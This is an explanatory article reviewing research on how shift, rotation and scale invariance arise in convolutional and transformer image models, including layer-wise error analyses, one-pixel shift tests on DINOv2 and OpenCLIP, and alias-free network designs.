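Azulay and Weiss measured how sensitivity to shifts builds up inside three pretrained networks. They trained classifiers, called readouts, on the outputs of layers at different depths and checked how often each readout's prediction changed when the crop moved by one pixel. Predictions from early layers changed in under 5% of cases, and the rate rose with layer depth. The early readouts were presumably much less accurate than the full network, so their stability doesn't make them better at classifying shifted pictures.

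This result is compatible with Kanbak and colleagues' finding, using ManiFool, that deeper ResNets are more invariant. The readout experiment compares layers inside one network, while Kanbak and colleagues compared the final predictions of whole networks. Later layers in a network come after more subsampling steps, but deeper ResNets don't have more of these steps. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 both subsample five times, and the extra layers sit between those steps. Both networks can become less invariant from their first layer to their last, with the deeper one still ending up more invariant than the shallower one.

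*A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) proves that, under mild conditions, features become more invariant to shifts as a network gets deeper. The amount of invariance depends on the pooling factors, which describe how much each layer shrinks its maps. If three layers each halve the map, an eight-pixel shift in the picture becomes a one-position shift in the features. Because the invariance comes from this shrinking, the theorem gives no reason to expect ResNet-152 to be more invariant than ResNet-18, which shrinks its maps by the same total factor.

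*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) adds that results of this kind apply to continuous signals. Real feature maps are grids of numbers, and subsampling a grid loses information, which can greatly reduce shift invariance. In practice, the shrinking that helps in the theorem also causes aliasing.

### Which layers cause the error

Gruver and colleagues used the Lie derivative, their measure of how fast an output begins to change as a picture moves, to divide the total error among a network's layers. For a network with *N* layers,

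$$
\mathcal{L}(\text{network}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{i}\,\mathcal{L}f_i
$$

where ℒ*f*ᵢ is the error that layer *i* introduces and *J*ᵢ describes how the later layers amplify or dampen it. An extra layer adds a term to the sum, but it can also dampen the errors from every layer before it. The formula alone therefore doesn't settle whether depth helps.

The measurements used at most 100 ImageNet pictures per network. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as the ReLU. In the vision transformers and Mixers, the largest source was the patch embedding, the first step, which turns each patch into a list of numbers. The rest was spread fairly evenly over the attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps. These shares are only a rough guide, because errors from different layers can partly cancel.

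Patch embedding is a convolution whose stride equals the patch size. In ViT-B/16, shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, and the original patches reappear only after a shift of 16 pixels. With 32-pixel patches, they reappear only after a shift of 32 pixels, which may be one reason transformers with larger patches did worse in the worst-case searches.

Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tested how much the starting point of the patch grid matters when labelling every pixel in a scene. Averaging the predictions from four grids, offset by half a patch, raised the overlap with the correct labels from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2 and from 48.8% to 49.6% for its successor, DINOv3. Not all of this kind of gain is due to the grid, since averaging over four ordinary shifts gave about half the improvement on street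 scenes. Ercan didn't test ImageNet classification, where one label covers the whole picture and the effect may be smaller.

### Rotation and scaling

Gruver and colleagues found that error is divided among the layers of a ResNet-50 in almost the same way for rotation and scaling as for shifts. They take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause in all three. That is plausible for the very small transformations they measured, but larger rotations and changes of size introduce a problem unrelated to aliasing.

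Convolution reuses a filter at every position but not at every angle or size. A filter that detects vertical edges no longer matches them after a quarter turn, and a filter that fits a small wheel doesn't fit one twice as large. A network can recognise both versions only if it has learned filters for each or its designers have built in the symmetry. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) takes the second approach with a transformer designed to be equivariant to rotations and mirror reflections.

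Protection against shifts doesn't protect a model against rotation. *What DINO saw* tested a version of DINOv2 with a different way of encoding patch positions. Its score for labelling image regions was 0.769 both before and after a cyclic shift, but fell to 0.445 after a quarter turn, slightly below the original DINOv2's 0.456. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that all their versions of VGG-16, including those with global pooling, lost accuracy steadily as rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees.

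Extra layers or parameters can therefore make an ordinary network more robust to rotation and scaling only by helping it learn.

### What a larger network can learn

Gruver and colleagues argue that size helps produce invariance. Convolutional networks and transformers share many kinds of steps that can cause aliasing, so neither starts with a decisive advantage. Data augmentation adds shifted and resized copies of the training pictures, and a network with more capacity can fit the invariances in those copies more closely.

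In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) found that data augmentation mattered most for invariance to shifts, while the number of pooling layers and filter size had only a secondary effect. This supports the view that networks mostly learn their invariance.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared a network's sensitivity to smooth deformations of a picture with its sensitivity to generic changes. The ratio *R* was about 1 before training and fell by several orders of magnitude during it in the best architectures. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly

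$$
\varepsilon \approx 0.2\sqrt{R}
$$

As *R* fell from 0.09 to 0.01, error would thus fall from 6% to 2%. This is consistent with the link between accuracy and robustness in the surveys of ImageNet models, though it doesn't show which causes the other.

Michaeli and Soudry compared the nano version of XCiT with the larger small version, using the same training recipe. The small version lost less accuracy in the worst case, and it kept the same answer after a random cyclic shift for 91.4% of pictures, against 83.7% for the nano version. Both have 12 layers, but the small version is wider. This counts against Wang and colleagues' claim that width helps little, at least for shifts of a few pixels. However, the wider model was also 11.6 points more accurate on unaltered pictures, and the experiment included no deeper version for comparison.

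Learned invariance may not extend far beyond the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, where shifting any picture leaves the output unchanged, from partial invariance, where this holds only for pictures similar to those in the training set. Training encourages only partial invariance, because a network can classify every training picture correctly without handling shifts of dissimilar pictures.

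ImageNet makes this limitation worse because photographers tend to frame their subjects in the same way. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Statistical tests on the other categories also showed strong biases in the position and size of objects. A network can learn to ignore small shifts in close-ups without learning to ignore them when the terrier is far from the camera.

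This fits Azulay and Weiss's finding that one-pixel shifts change the answer mostly for atypical pictures. They measured typicality by the average correlation between a picture's features in a ResNet-50 and those of the ten most similar training pictures. All the pictures were ordinary crops like those used in training, so unfamiliar black borders can't explain the difference. Three different networks failed at similar rates, which suggests that the shared training set mattered more than their designs. The pattern remained with blurring before subsampling, and the answer still changed up to 20% of the time for atypical pictures.

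More augmentation had a similarly narrow effect. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 on shrunken and shifted CIFAR-10 images, and another on enlarged and cropped ones. Each model's predictions became more stable mainly within the range of changes it had seen in training.

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, found the same weakness on images degraded by noise, blur and similar effects. As the degradation became more severe, the share of accuracy that ordinary networks lost to the worst shift of a pixel or less grew from 5% to as much as 23%. (One sentence in the paper attributes these losses to the alias-free network, but the paper's results show that network losing no accuracy to these shifts.) A large network that resists shifts on ImageNet photographs may therefore resist them less well on grainy security-camera footage.

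### One-pixel shifts in large pretrained models

A larger and more varied training set might solve the problem if it leaves fewer unfamiliar cases. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss tested this on DINOv2 and on OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion captioned pictures. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully in view, and imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel picture.

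They checked the predicted category and the training picture whose features were closest to those of the test picture, chosen from 1,300 pictures of the same category. For each of these two outputs, they measured consistency under random one-pixel shifts and worst-case robustness, which is the share of pictures for which no one-pixel shift changes the output. Unlike worst-case accuracy, worst-case robustness doesn't require a correct answer. The table gives percentages.

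| Model | Closest picture, consistency | Closest picture, worst case | Category, consistency | Category, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 46.3 | 94.5 | 86.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 83.1 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 65.6 | 97.9 | 94.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 82.0 | 57.0 | 94.4 | 85.4 |
| DINOv2 | 84.8 | 62.4 | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 96.5 | 89.8 | 99.1 | 97.3 |

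The paper emphasises DINOv2's consistency of below 85% and worst-case robustness of below 63%, both measured on the closest picture. This is a strict test, since a tiny change in the features can swap two nearly identical matches, and it matters most to people who use the features for other tasks. DINOv2's predicted category was much steadier, with 97.6% consistency and 93.5% worst-case robustness.

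ConvNeXt-L did at least as well as DINOv2 on all four measures, although it had only ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. OpenCLIP did worse than the small ConvNeXt-T on all four, so a huge training set doesn't guarantee invariance. Size seems to help within the ConvNeXt family. With shifts of up to nine pixels, ConvNeXt-L kept the same predicted category under every shift for 85.7% of pictures, compared with 75.2% for ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt-L has about seven times as many parameters, but it is also deeper, wider and more accurate, so this comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

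Shifman and Weiss also improved DINOv2 without retraining it. Their method scores every possible crop of 140 by 140 pixels with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. When the picture moves slightly, the same crop usually wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, the chance that no shift of up to Δ pixels changes the choice is at least

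$$
\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2
$$

for pictures *n* pixels wide and crops *k* pixels wide. With *n* = 224, *k* = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or about 91%. In the experiment, DINOv2's worst-case robustness for the closest picture rose from 62% to 95%, and its accuracy fell by less than two points. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts, to 42% at nine pixels.

### What an alias-free network guarantees

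The alias-free ConvNeXt in the table comes from *Alias-Free Convnets*, in which Michaeli and colleagues removed aliasing from every step, including the nonlinear ones. They replaced the usual activation function with a quadratic polynomial, *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*². Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, whereas a ReLU can create arbitrarily high frequencies. The network can therefore switch to a finer grid, apply the polynomial, filter out the excess frequencies and return to the original grid without aliasing. Michaeli and colleagues also changed the normalisation, which had rescaled each position separately.

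The modified network has the same depth as the original and only slightly more parameters, but it is provably invariant to cyclic shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Consistency under random whole-pixel shifts rose from 94.8% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.0%.

An earlier method, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which positions to keep based on the picture's content. It guarantees invariance only to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Its worst-case accuracy over a set of fractional shifts was 76.3%, slightly below the ordinary network's 77.8%.

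The alias-free guarantee holds only for cyclic shifts. When a camera turns, part of the scene leaves the frame, and no network can reliably classify the object if it was in the lost part. The guarantee also assumes ideal interpolation between pixels, so it doesn't strictly apply to software that uses bilinear interpolation. Cyclic shifts are realistic in a few cases, such as an object on a uniform background or a 360-degree panorama rotated horizontally.

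The design brings smaller gains outside those cases. With realistic crop shifts of up to ten pixels, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the ordinary network's. In Shifman and Weiss's test, a realistic one-pixel shift could still change the closest picture for about 10% of photographs.

Michaeli and Soudry extended the approach to transformers in 2025. Standard attention compares patches with one another, and a shift smaller than a patch alters their contents. XCiT instead compares channels across the whole picture, and a cyclic shift doesn't change those comparisons if there is no aliasing. Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard activation function because a polynomial one reduced accuracy too much, so consistency is about 99% instead of 100%. Their small model also did better than the other transformers they tested under realistic shifts of up to six pixels.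 ViT-Base has more than three times as many parameters, but it lost the most accuracy of all when the crop moved.

These designs take much longer to train. The alias-free ConvNeXt took 418 hours instead of 84 on the same eight graphics cards, and the small alias-free transformer took 487 hours instead of 69. Both guarantees cover only shifts, so resistance to rotation and scaling still depends on what the network learns from its training images.
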